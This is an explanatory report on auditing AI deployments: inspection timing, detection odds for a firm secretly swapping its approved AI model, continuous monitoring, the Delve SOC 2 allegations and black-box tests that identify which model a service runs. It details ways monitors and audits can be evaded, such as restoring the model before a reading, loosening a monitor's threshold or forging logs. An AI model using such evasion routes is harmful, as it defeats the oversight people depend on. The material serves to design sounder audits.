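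Some inspections depend on people and documents that may not be available without notice. Hinchcliff and colleagues consider announced visits indispensable for standards that require a hospital to gather evidence in advance, such as how it handles complaints. The FDA still announces some domestic inspections so that the right records and staff will be there.

A company that is given time to gather documents can also use that time to forge them. An inspector can reduce this risk by arriving unannounced, copying the most important records on the spot, and scheduling the interviews and remaining paperwork for later.

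### How quickly a firm can switch its AI model back

Makofske concludes that scheduled remote inspections are a poor substitute for surprise visits wherever compliance can change between when an inspection is scheduled and when it starts. A firm can switch AI models in much less time than that. If Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, has replaced model X with a cheaper one and a single setting determines which model its agents use, an engineer can restore the setting and restart the agents within minutes. Turning the monitor back on may be just as quick.

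An announced visit would therefore be almost useless for checking which model Larkmoor normally runs. Preparing for it would not bring a lasting improvement either, because the engineer can change the setting back as soon as the auditor leaves.

A surprise visit works only if the auditor gets a reading before anyone at Larkmoor can react. If the auditor arrives at 9:00, waits for a visitor's badge and receives a login at 9:40, Larkmoor has had 40 minutes' notice, far more than it needs. The auditor should arrange access months earlier and take the first reading without telling anyone. Even this fails if Larkmoor's software recognizes the auditor's login and automatically switches the model.

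Other parts of Larkmoor's claim take longer to fake. If the firm never built the monitor, it may need weeks to produce one that works. If it claims that trained employees review every payment the monitor holds but has none, it would have to find and train them. An auditor could discover either problem even after giving a few days' notice.

Evidence about the past can also be harder to change than the system. If Larkmoor rents model X from a supplier, the supplier's bills show how much the firm used it in each of the previous 11 months, whatever is running on the day of the visit. The auditor should get these bills directly from the supplier, for the same reason EY should have written to the bank. If Larkmoor runs the model on its own machines, no such bills exist, and the auditor has to catch the cheaper model while it is running.

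## How often, and how predictably, should inspectors come?

To learn how the timing of inspections affects an organization, researchers need records of what it does when no inspector is there, which regulators rarely have. Satellites provided such records for air pollution in the United States, and payroll and patient data provided them for American nursing homes. In both cases, organizations behaved better when they could expect a check than when they could not.

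### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air and uses more than 1,200 monitoring sites to check whether counties comply. Most monitors collect particles on a filter that staff have to change and analyze, so many sites run only one day in six, on a calendar the EPA publishes before the year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Near the 1,193 sites monitored every sixth day, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine particles had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit.

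Several comparisons suggest that the calendar caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that monitor every day, or around monitors that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure. Pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and barely changed on other days. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to the days in between.

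It is less clear who did this. The EPA penalizes whole counties, so one factory gains little by cutting back alone, but local governments have a strong reason to coordinate. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and these were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can hardly account for the whole gap.

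At sites that monitor one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Doubling the frequency from one day in six may therefore remove most of the problem. But the EPA often puts the more frequent schedules in more polluted areas, so the two groups of sites differ in other ways. Zou also still found a gap at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor. Daily monitoring would leave no unmonitored days, but it costs about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, according to EPA figures from 1993. Random days would also prevent polluters from predicting when monitoring will happen, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one costs more to administer.

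### Nursing homes between inspections

American nursing homes do not know the date of their main inspection, but they can make a good guess. Federal law requires a visit at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74% of visits come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of another visit stays close to zero for about 35 weeks, then climbs steeply.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, combined daily payroll records with data on patient care into a single measure of each nursing home's effort, including nursing hours and how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs. Effort stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check whether the home has corrected its violations. It then drops to a low level and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Patients' survival follows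 the same pattern.

Sicker patients do not seem to explain the dip in survival, because patients' expected survival, judged from their condition before admission, hardly changed between inspections. Tip-offs probably do not explain the rise in effort either, because it begins months before an inspection. In states that inspect more often, homes start to increase their effort sooner, as they would if they were anticipating the next inspection from the usual schedule.

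The researchers then built a model in which a home weighs the cost of effort this week against the result of an inspection that might come soon. They used it to simulate different schedules:

| Schedule, with about the same number of inspections | Lives saved | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current, partly predictable | 886 a year more than with no inspections | baseline |
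| Fully unpredictable | 10% more than now | 2.7% less |
| Fixed dates that homes know | 12.9% fewer than now | less than 1% more |

Making the dates unpredictable would thus save about 89 more lives a year, the same number as 10% more inspections would save on the current schedule. It would also make additional inspections 50% more effective at saving lives. In the November 2025 version, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) estimated the gain at 12.2%, equal to 12% more inspections, and the loss of information at 2.6%. The revision reduced the estimated gain by almost a fifth but did not change the conclusion. All of these numbers come from a simulation, and no regulator has yet tested the random schedule on nursing homes.

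The regulator loses information because random visits leave some homes uninspected for a long time. If every home had the same chance of a visit each day and got one visit a year on average, about 29% of the gaps between visits would be longer than 15 months. Congress would have to relax the present limit on these gaps to allow this.

Many other unannounced inspections are also predictable. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last visit helps a lot in predicting when the next one will come at mines, public housing, drug and food factories, and New York City restaurants.

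### Why a steady risk motivates better

Nursing homes make more effort as the risk of inspection rises, but each further increase in risk adds less effort. Suppose a home adds four hours of nursing in a week when the chance of an inspection is 1%, and eight hours when it is 4%. For the same expected number of inspections, a regulator can put the whole risk into one week out of four and get eight extra hours over the four weeks, or spread it evenly at 1% a week and get 16.

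Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) reached a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. In the model, a firm's quality can change at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. The regulator publishes each inspection's results, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good. Effort today raises those earnings only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection, so a distant inspection motivates the firm less than a near one.

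As an example, suppose an inspection loses half its motivating force for every eight months it lies ahead. The firm makes an effort only if the next inspection has at least half the force of one that happens right now. If the date is random, the firm averages over the possible dates. The model then gives these results:

| Schedule | Inspections needed per firm per year |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 1.5 |
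| The same risk every day | 1.04 |
| A four-month pause, then a 41% chance of an immediate inspection, then the same risk every day | 1.12 |

If inspection dates are fixed, the regulator has to come every eight months, or the firm would stop trying right after each visit. As the next date approaches, the firm has far more motivation than it needs. A constant risk of inspection gives it just enough motivation every day.

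Varas and colleagues found that fixed dates work better when the regulator mainly wants information. Soon after an inspection, the regulator still knows the firm's quality, so it would learn little from another visit. Regular intervals avoid both these wasted visits and very long gaps. Fixed dates may therefore suit a regulator that wants to find hazards in firms that already care about safety.

If the regulator wants both information and effort, the best schedule may be a mixture like the one in the last row of the table. After each inspection, inspections pause. When the pause ends, there is some chance of an immediate inspection, and that prospect keeps the firm working through the pause. If no inspection comes then, the chance of an inspection stays constant until one does.

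A regulator that oversees many firms can run this schedule with two lists. It puts recently inspected firms on the first list and doesn't visit them for a set time. When that time is up, it inspects some of them and moves the rest to the second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random, regardless of how long they have been there.

The pause is safe only if quality changes slowly. A nursing home that has hired good nurses will probably still employ most of them a month later. But Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, could run a cheaper AI model for the whole pause and restore the approved one on the last day. In the model of Varas and colleagues, the longest workable pause gets shorter when quality can change faster, so for Larkmoor it would be close to zero.

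### When fixed dates are better

Whether inspections should be predictable also depends on the type of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) describes a theoretical result that random inspections motivate best when the task is to avoid a breakdown, and fixed inspections when the task is to achieve a breakthrough.

A firm that neglects safety may have an accident before the inspector arrives, so a visit far in the future hardly worries it, and the regulator needs some chance of a visit very soon. A research team that neglects its work, by contrast, only delays its discovery and will still be spending its funding when the inspector comes on the agreed date. Larkmoor's safeguard exists to prevent bad payments, so this reasoning favors random visits to check that the safeguard is running.

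Achim and Knoepfle's own main result seems to favor predictable inspections instead. In their model, a firm reports its violations to an inspector, who can fine it and can visit to check reports of compliance. In the best arrangement they found, the inspector visits at fixed intervals. A firm that reports a violation early pays a smaller fine, and the inspector then stays away until the firm reports that it is complying again.

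Fixed dates work better than random ones because the inspector can't be trusted to keep to a random schedule. If the arrangement works, the firm reports honestly, so the inspector already knows what a visit would find and is tempted to skip it to save money. With fixed dates, the firm would notice a missed visit at once, conclude that the inspector had stopped paying attention, and stop complying, so the inspector comes. With random dates, the firm can't tell whether the inspector skipped a visit or none was due.

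Achim and Knoepfle show that a random schedule would cost less than the fixed one if the inspector could commit to it. Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator will carry out the schedule it has chosen, so their disagreement with Achim and Knoepfle is mostly about whether the inspector can be trusted to do so.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make such a promise believable. One is to have different institutions plan the inspections and carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin orders the audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the institution that decides on an inspection does not bear its cost. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results, so that anyone can count the visits.

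The bank that relies on the audit of Larkmoor could pick the inspection dates at random and pay for each visit. An auditor with 100 clients could also promise to inspect eight of them, chosen by lot, every month and publish the list afterward. Without an arrangement like these, an auditor paid a flat fee makes more money by visiting less often, and nobody outside would notice.

### The chance of catching a ten-day swap

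Suppose Larkmoor replaces its approved model X with a cheaper one for *d* days and then puts X back. The auditor comes at fully random times, on average *r* times a year. Each visit that falls within the swap has a probability *s* of catching it. On any one day, Larkmoor's risk is about *r* × *s* / 365. The chance of getting through all *d* days shrinks exponentially, so the probability that the auditor catches the swap is:

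1 − e^(−*r* × *s* × *d* / 365)

Here e is the constant 2.718. If every visit during the swap catches it (*s* = 1), the formula gives these results:

| Visits per year | One-day swap | Ten-day swap | 90-day swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 12 | 3% | 28% | 95% |
| 52 | 13% | 76% | over 99% |
| 109 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

Four random visits a year are a reasonable check on a change that lasts for months, but they miss about 90% of swaps that last ten days. To catch 95% of those swaps, the auditor would have to come about 109 times a year, or roughly every three days. Makers of medical devices in Europe must get at least one unannounced visit every five years. At that minimum rate, surprise visits alone would catch a ten-day lapse about 0.5% of the time.

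Random visits that average one a week still miss a quarter of the ten-day swaps, because some gaps between visits last longer than ten days. Visits at the same hour every Monday would catch all of them, but Larkmoor would know the hour and could run the cheaper model from Monday afternoon to Sunday night with no risk of being caught.

Auditing at one random moment in each calendar week has a similar weakness. Once the auditor has left, Larkmoor won't be audited again that week. It could run the cheaper model for the remaining time, which is half the week on average, and restore X before the next week begins.

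A small number of clean visits is also weak evidence of compliance throughout the year. Suppose Larkmoor runs the cheaper model for half of the year, in periods scattered at random. Four random visits would all miss it about 6% of the time. Twelve clean visits would show, with 95% confidence, that the cheaper model ran for no more than 22% of the year. With 52, the limit falls to about 6%. The bank and the insurer should therefore ask how many visits there were, as well as whether they were clean.

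### Thorough visits or frequent ones

In the formula, doubling *s* has the same effect as doubling the number of visits. Suppose Larkmoor puts the cheaper model on only 20 of its 200 machines. An auditor who checks five machines at random has a 41% chance of including at least one of the 20, so *s* is 41%. With weekly visits, the chance of catching a ten-day swap is 44%, compared with 76% in the table. Checking 20 machines per visit raises *s* to 89% and the chance of detection to 72%. If checking another machine takes a few minutes and another visit takes a day, the auditor should check more machines per visit before adding visits.

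Regulators can also lower *s* without changing how often they visit. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, reported in July that American regulators would begin shorter inspections on September 8 at about 12% of nursing homes, which they consider lower risk. Inspectors there carry out fewer checks and look at a smaller sample of residents. The group opposes the change because it expects more harm to go unnoticed. Under the formula, the same number of shorter visits will catch fewer problems at these homes, but regulators could partly offset this by using the time saved to inspect riskier ones.

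### How large the penalty has to be

An auditor who misses most swaps may still deter them. Each day of the swap saves Larkmoor some money but carries a small risk of a penalty, which includes lost customers as well as fines. If Larkmoor cares only about its average profit, the swap does not pay when:

daily gain < *r* × *s* × penalty / 365

Suppose the cheaper model saves Larkmoor $2,000 a day, the penalty is $100,000, and every visit during a swap catches it. With four visits a year, the expected penalty is about $1,100 for each day of the swap, so the swap is profitable. Increasing the number of visits to 12 raises the expected penalty to about $3,300 a day, and the swap loses money. Larkmoor would then have a reason not to try a ten-day swap, even though the auditor would have only a 28% chance of catching it.

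The length of the swap does not appear in the condition because a shorter swap is harder to catch but also saves less, and the two effects cancel out. Inspections can therefore deter swaps at a much lower frequency than they would need to detect them reliably. However, the insurer may want to know what Larkmoor was running on the day of a particular loss, and for that it needs detection.

The auditor could also keep to four visits a year if the penalty rose above $182,500. But a penalty works only if the firm can pay it. If Larkmoor would go bankrupt at $150,000, a larger fine deters it no further, and the auditor has to come at least five times a year. The penalty may also fail to deter the person who makes the decision. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's costs might order the swap even if the company can expect to lose by it.

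The condition has to hold every day. When inspectors come on a known schedule, the average risk over the year may look sufficient even though the risk on most days is zero. The counties in Zou's study, for example, could pollute on five days out of six without affecting the official record.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidental changes. If a faulty update replaces the model, nobody at Larkmoor has weighed the gain against the penalty, and only frequent checks will shorten the time until someone notices.

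### If Larkmoor can undo the swap while the auditor waits

These calculations all assume that the auditor gets a reading before Larkmoor can put model X back. If Larkmoor can always undo the swap while the auditor waits at reception, *s* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, whether the auditor comes four times a year or 400. The expected penalty is then zero too, so any saving makes the swap worthwhile.

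The visits would barely inconvenience Larkmoor. With four three-day visits a year, it would run model X, the approved model, for 12 days and the cheaper one for the other 353. The auditor would see model X every time and report four clean results.

If the auditor gets a reading in time on one visit out of ten, *s* is 0.1, and catching 95% of ten-day swaps would take about 1,090 visits a year, or three a day. Getting the reading in time on every visit would cut that to 109, so the auditor should shorten the wait before adding visits. Even 109 visits a year is too many for people who have to travel to the site, and catching one-day swaps would take ten times as many, so software has to take the readings.

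## Does continuous monitoring help when the organization runs the monitor?

Continuous assurance means checking a system all the time, or at every relevant event, so that someone notices a change soon after it happens. Software can check every minute, often enough to catch the one-day model swaps that visiting auditors would mostly miss. But the software usually runs on the audited organization's computers and reads data that the organization produces.

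### Audit checks inside the accounting system

In 1989 two accounting researchers, Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy, proposed putting audit checks inside a company's database software. Their "embedded audit module" tests transactions as the company records them and copies any that break a rule into a file for the auditor. One rule might forbid the same person to register a new supplier and approve a payment to it. In 1991 Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for auditing large billing systems. It took figures from the billing reports, compared them with expected values and alerted the auditors when they differed too much.

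If an auditor examines 60 of a million payments at the end of the year, there is a 0.006% chance that a particular bad payment is among them. An embedded module tests that payment as it goes through, if one of its rules covers the problem.

However, the module can only test what the company records. Wirecard's invented sales could have passed many such tests because sham contracts and false letters from a trustee supported them.

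Someone also has to review the exceptions. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, sends 100,000 payments a day and the rules wrongly flag 0.5% of them, producing 500 false alarms a day. That is far too many for an outside auditor to review. If Larkmoor's own staff review them, they can dismiss a real problem along with the false alarms. They will also want to loosen the rules, and they can cite the number of false alarms as the reason.

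Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI companies use continuous auditing to complement periodic audits. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, and even a rapid special review takes six to eight weeks, whereas automated checks can find a problem almost at once. But automated checks are expensive to set up, and someone still has to oversee them.

### Who controlled the readings in two Chinese studies

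China's central government long relied on local officials to report air pollution, although it judged them partly by their results. In the 2010s it introduced automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to the central authorities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. The reported levels jumped by 35% and stayed higher.

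If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had been about 26% too low. A real rise in pollution is unlikely to explain the jump in readings, because cities changed their monitors on different dates. Better instruments may account for part of it. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because they trusted the old numbers.

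The important change was that local officials no longer handled the numbers before they reached the central government. Infrequent measurement was not the main problem, since the cities had already been reporting daily.

Chinese coal power plants run monitors in their own chimneys that continuously measure sulfur dioxide, a harmful gas, and send the readings to the authorities. In July 2014 the legal limit for existing plants fell to 200 milligrams per cubic meter in most of the country and to 50 in "key regions" with severe pollution. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite data in *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (2018).

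The plants' reports and the satellite data broadly agreed where the new limit was looser. In the key regions, the plants reported large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm. Plants there had the most to gain from false readings because their limit was four times as strict.

The mismatch does not prove that any particular plant cheated. A satellite measures the gas in the air over a whole area, which may include factories and other plants, so it can miss a real reduction at one chimney. It was also much less precise than the instruments in the chimneys, but no plant manager could adjust it, so it could serve as a check on a continuous record that the plants controlled.

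### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that entrust data to a software supplier often ask it for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In the report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the supplier has suitable controls to protect the data. Gomez and colleagues list SOC 2 among the kinds of assurance that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already obtain.

Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that writes the rules for SOC 2 reports, explains them in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). A SOC 2 report gives a licensed accountant's opinion, although suppliers often advertise it as a certificate. The accountant has to examine the evidence and sign the opinion, which carries the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The report can cover any combination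 of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had very different things examined.

In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes a security adviser who says that even a Type II report covers only selected controls during a limited period. A customer who reads the report six months after that period ends learns nothing from it about those six months.

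For Larkmoor, the choice of controls matters as much as the period. The firm could get a clean Type II report on its passwords, backups and staff training without the accountant looking at the AI model that screens its payments. In late October 2026 the AICPA proposed the first substantial rewrite of the criteria since 2017, which would add AI risks to much of the guidance, according to Fitzgerald (2026). If adopted, the changes would apply to examinations that begin on or after December 31, 2027.

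### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded by two MIT dropouts, sells software that helps companies get through SOC 2 and similar audits. It markets AI agents that collect evidence and check for gaps in compliance. In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver accused the company of faking its customers' compliance (*Delve*, 2026). Delve denies this, and its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026).

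DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports. The drafts included 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same clumsy sentence about security software. This is the best-known figure in the affair, but it shows only that the reports shared a template, not that they were identical throughout.

The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports in the leak had identical test procedures and conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. All of them also stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in those months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be less than one in 500,000.

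DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own company. Even rows with nonsense entries such as "sdf", apparently typed as a test, had produced draft reports containing the nonsense. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports, and the only change in the text was the auditor's digital signature, so the auditors had not rewritten those drafts before signing them.

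Other allegations concern the monitoring itself. DeepDelver writes that most of Delve's connections to clients' systems were forms for uploading screenshots, and that Delve recorded security checks as passed for employees who had never done them. If this is true, much of the supposedly continuous monitoring consisted of screenshots that clients took or records of checks that were never done.

The table compares the main allegations with the answers in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and with changes Delve announced later. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, described most of these changes in the statement *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

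| Allegation | Delve's answer | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | It provides drafts, and licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | It halted automation that interacts with audit workflows |
| The reports were copies of one template | Standard controls naturally lead to similar wording | It offered customers free new audits |
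| Clients could adopt invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings | These were templates that customers had to revise | It promised clearer labels on templates |
| The audit firms signed without checking | They were independent, accredited firms | It began removing firms that did not meet its standards |
| Most integrations were manual | It had more than 120 automated integrations | It promised to publish demonstrations of the platform |

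Delve's answer about standard wording is reasonable for policies and lists of controls, which many companies share, but much weaker for the test results, which depend on what happened at each company.

None of the later changes is an admission of fraud. Kaushik apologized for inconveniencing customers and wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standard while growing quickly. He also confirmed that the leaked spreadsheet was Delve's, but alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretenses to steal the spreadsheet. Even if it was stolen, that does not affect whether the conclusions in the drafts came before the evidence.

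Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The removal may show a loss of confidence, but it is not a finding about the reports. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

### Why one report could look normal

Accountants had worried about this part of the market before the accusations became public. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported warnings that pushing for quick, cheap reports could harm quality. Pawlicki later described the worst cases as reports that a software vendor drafts and an accountant signs without doing any work. She stressed that most companies and accountants do SOC reports properly.

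In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accountants' work, how to look for such cases. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not mention Delve, but it explains that a firm breaks professional standards if it ignores each client's risks and produces identical reports, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers often can't detect this from one file, so if they see warning signs they may need to compare about five.

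A customer normally sees only one supplier's report, which may read fine on its own. Monthly reports would not help if they all came from the same template. A customer can still ask who designed the tests, and whether the auditor got the evidence directly or through the software vendor. The contract between the auditor and the vendor may show this. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) tells accountants to watch for terms that give the vendor control over evidence or professional judgment.

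### The European specification for continuous AI audits

In January 2026 ETSI, a European standards organization, published TS 104 008, a specification for continuously checking whether an AI system meets laws and standards. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, describes its three layers:

- In scoping, the organization gathers all the requirements that apply to the system, including its own policies.
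- In operationalization, it turns them into measurements and thresholds, and sets up the software that will take the measurements.
- In the continuous loop, the software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's status, and the organization follows up on any problems.

The specification allows three arrangements: a provider may assess itself, an independent body may review the results and attest to them, or an accredited certifier may maintain a "living certificate" that it can renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. If the provider assesses itself, its customers get frequent updates, but these are still the provider's own claims.

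Before the loop starts, stakeholders have to review and approve the measurements and thresholds, and the organization must have the expertise, monitoring equipment and risk management. Brown therefore argues that continuous auditing moves the point-in-time audit rather than abolishing it. Somebody still has to examine, on a particular day, whether the software measures the right things. The software cannot check this itself, and a second AI system that checks the first would need its own examination.

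Brown runs a company that sells such examinations, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but Larkmoor's case supports him. Suppose its specification measures the percentage of time the payment monitor is running, and the reading is 99.9%. If an engineer raises the level of suspicion needed to hold a payment so high that the monitor holds almost none, the reading stays at 99.9% and the software reports no problem.

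A better measurement would be the share of known bad test payments that the monitor holds. The auditor could also count how many payments in the bank's own record have a verdict from the monitor. Even then, if Larkmoor may leave 1% of its 100,000 daily payments unchecked before an alarm goes off, it can send 1,000 payments of its choice around the monitor each day.

The initial audit also has to follow the data from the machines to the report. The auditor could have someone switch off the monitor on one test machine, without telling the people who maintain the log, and see whether an alarm arrives. If the log still shows the monitor running, the auditor has found a fault before anyone relies on the log. Staff could still tamper with the log later, so the auditor needs to repeat the test from time to time.

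Two features of the specification could weaken this first review. The organization has to repeat it only after "significant changes", so it could make the same mistake Boeing made when it kept its old hazard rating. In the third-party arrangement, the auditor "shall verify or formally accept" the scope and measurements the organization has defined. Brown takes this to mean that the auditor assumes responsibility for them, but the wording also seems to let the auditor accept them without much checking.

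Still, regulators have good reason to want more than yearly checks. Brown quotes a 2026 letter from APRA, the Australian financial regulator, which found that banks, insurers and pension funds were relying on occasional, sample-based checks of AI models that change over time. Few had continuous monitoring that could catch failures promptly. APRA also found that many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. Brown points out that a company that can't examine its AI once probably can't design a system to examine it continuously.

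### What more frequent readings add

Frequent readings are most useful when the organization wants to find the problem. If a faulty update turns off Larkmoor's monitor at night, an alarm within a minute could save the firm and its customers a lot of money.

Continuous checks do much less against forged logs than against failures that firms record honestly. Imagine 100 firms that all keep a minute-by-minute log of their safeguards. In 80 of them the safeguards work all year, in ten they fail and the log records it, and in the last ten they fail but the firm forges a clean log. After a year of readings, the auditor has caught the ten firms that logged their failures. Of the 90 that look clean, ten are forging, or 11%. Reading the logs every second instead of every minute would not change that figure.

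Frequent readings do help a little here if they leave the firm's control immediately. Suppose Larkmoor has to send the auditor a hash of its log every hour. If it later rewrites an old entry, the log will no longer match the hash. Larkmoor can still write a false entry at the time, unless the record comes from hardware whose signature it can't forge. But it has to invent the details before it knows what other evidence will turn up, such as a supplier's bill or the bank's list of payments. A detailed false record gives the auditor more chances to find a contradiction, if the auditor has independent evidence to compare it with.

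More readings also tell the auditor nothing about the 40 machines that Larkmoor left off its list, because those machines send none.

For the listed machines, the auditor does not need an independent reading every minute. Suppose Larkmoor's log is false on 10% of days. If the auditor takes independent readings on 29 randomly chosen days, and each reading can expose a false entry for that day, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. The auditor can then use the log for early warnings and the independent readings to test whether the log is accurate. To get those readings, the auditor needs a way to identify the model without relying on Larkmoor's staff or software.

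## Can an outsider tell which AI model is running by querying it?

An auditor who can't inspect a company's computers can still send questions to its AI system and compare the answers with those of the model the company claims to run. Auditors can usually tell one model from another this way. The method is much less reliable when the company runs a close variant of the claimed model or uses a different model for only a small share of its work.

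Sellers sometimes substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines 24 services through which unofficial resellers offered well-known AI models. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Two supposed versions of GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which other companies make. Unofficial resellers are an extreme case, so these figures don't show how often ordinary businesses swap models.

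### Why a model's name settles little

Some OpenAI responses include a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes under six OpenAI model names. They sent the same request 100 times in a row with identical settings, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

None of the six model names led to one stable configuration. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and even the steadiest, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, returned 37. The most common code for each name appeared in only 7.2% to 18.8% of its responses. Four of the six names included a date, which researchers and auditors often take as a sign that the model will not change.

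The code may change even when the model's behavior doesn't. OpenAI does not publish exactly what changes the code, and some causes may be harmless, such as a different type of chip, but an auditor can't tell these from the important ones. OpenAI has also marked the code as outdated and left it out of its newer interface.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a tool for auditing AI agents that records both the model name the tester requested and the name the provider reported. A mismatch would show that the provider had openly redirected the request to another model, but a provider that wants to hide a swap can report the expected name.

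### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

Three researchers, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, developed a statistical test that relies on the answers instead of the name. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the declared model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Send the same questions, with the same settings, to the service and to the trusted copy. Collect several answers to each question, because a model's answers vary.
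2. Take pairs of answers and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Average this count for pairs from the service, for pairs from the copy, and for mixed pairs.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
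5. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, conclude that the service and the copy differ.

Suppose two answers from the service match at 20 positions on average, two from the copy also match at 20, and one from each match at 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles reach 6, chance would produce a distance that large about 1.2% of the time, and the auditor concludes that the two differ.

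At the 5% threshold, the test also wrongly flags an honest service one time in 20. An auditor who ran it every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would cut that chance to about 5%, but the test would then miss more real substitutions.

### Compressed models and partial substitution

A company can save money by compressing the declared model (storing its weights with fewer digits) rather than replacing it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether several methods could detect this.

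Researchers first trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was right about 98% of the time when the answers came from entirely different models.

Asking the models what they were did not help much either, because they usually gave their family name and developer but could not reliably report their size or whether they were compressed. Standard benchmarks were also too coarse. On one, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

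The equality test described above caught compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models if every answer came from the compressed version. When only 20% of the answers came from it, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

Cai and colleagues got better results from token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Two models that write the same sentence may assign different probabilities to its tokens, which can help an outsider tell them apart. But the probabilities also vary slightly with hardware and software, so even an honest service's probabilities will not match the trusted copy's exactly.

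Few auditors can get all of these token probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers in the study returned none, and the others returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens. A provider can also stop returning them at any time.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings. Different models produce these in characteristic ways, so the results can identify a substitute model and provide an estimate of its share of the requests. An estimated share is more useful to a bank or an insurer than a yes or no, because a substitute that handles half of all payments is a bigger problem than one that handles 2%.

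### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The equality test needs several answers to the same question, and a provider may notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each question to the service only once. They use ordinary questions from real chatbot conversations.

For each question, they also collect 100 answers from the trusted copy and rank all 101 answers, including the service's, by how predictable their words are to the copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its ranks over 100 questions should spread out evenly. If too many of its answers fall near one end, the service is probably running something else.

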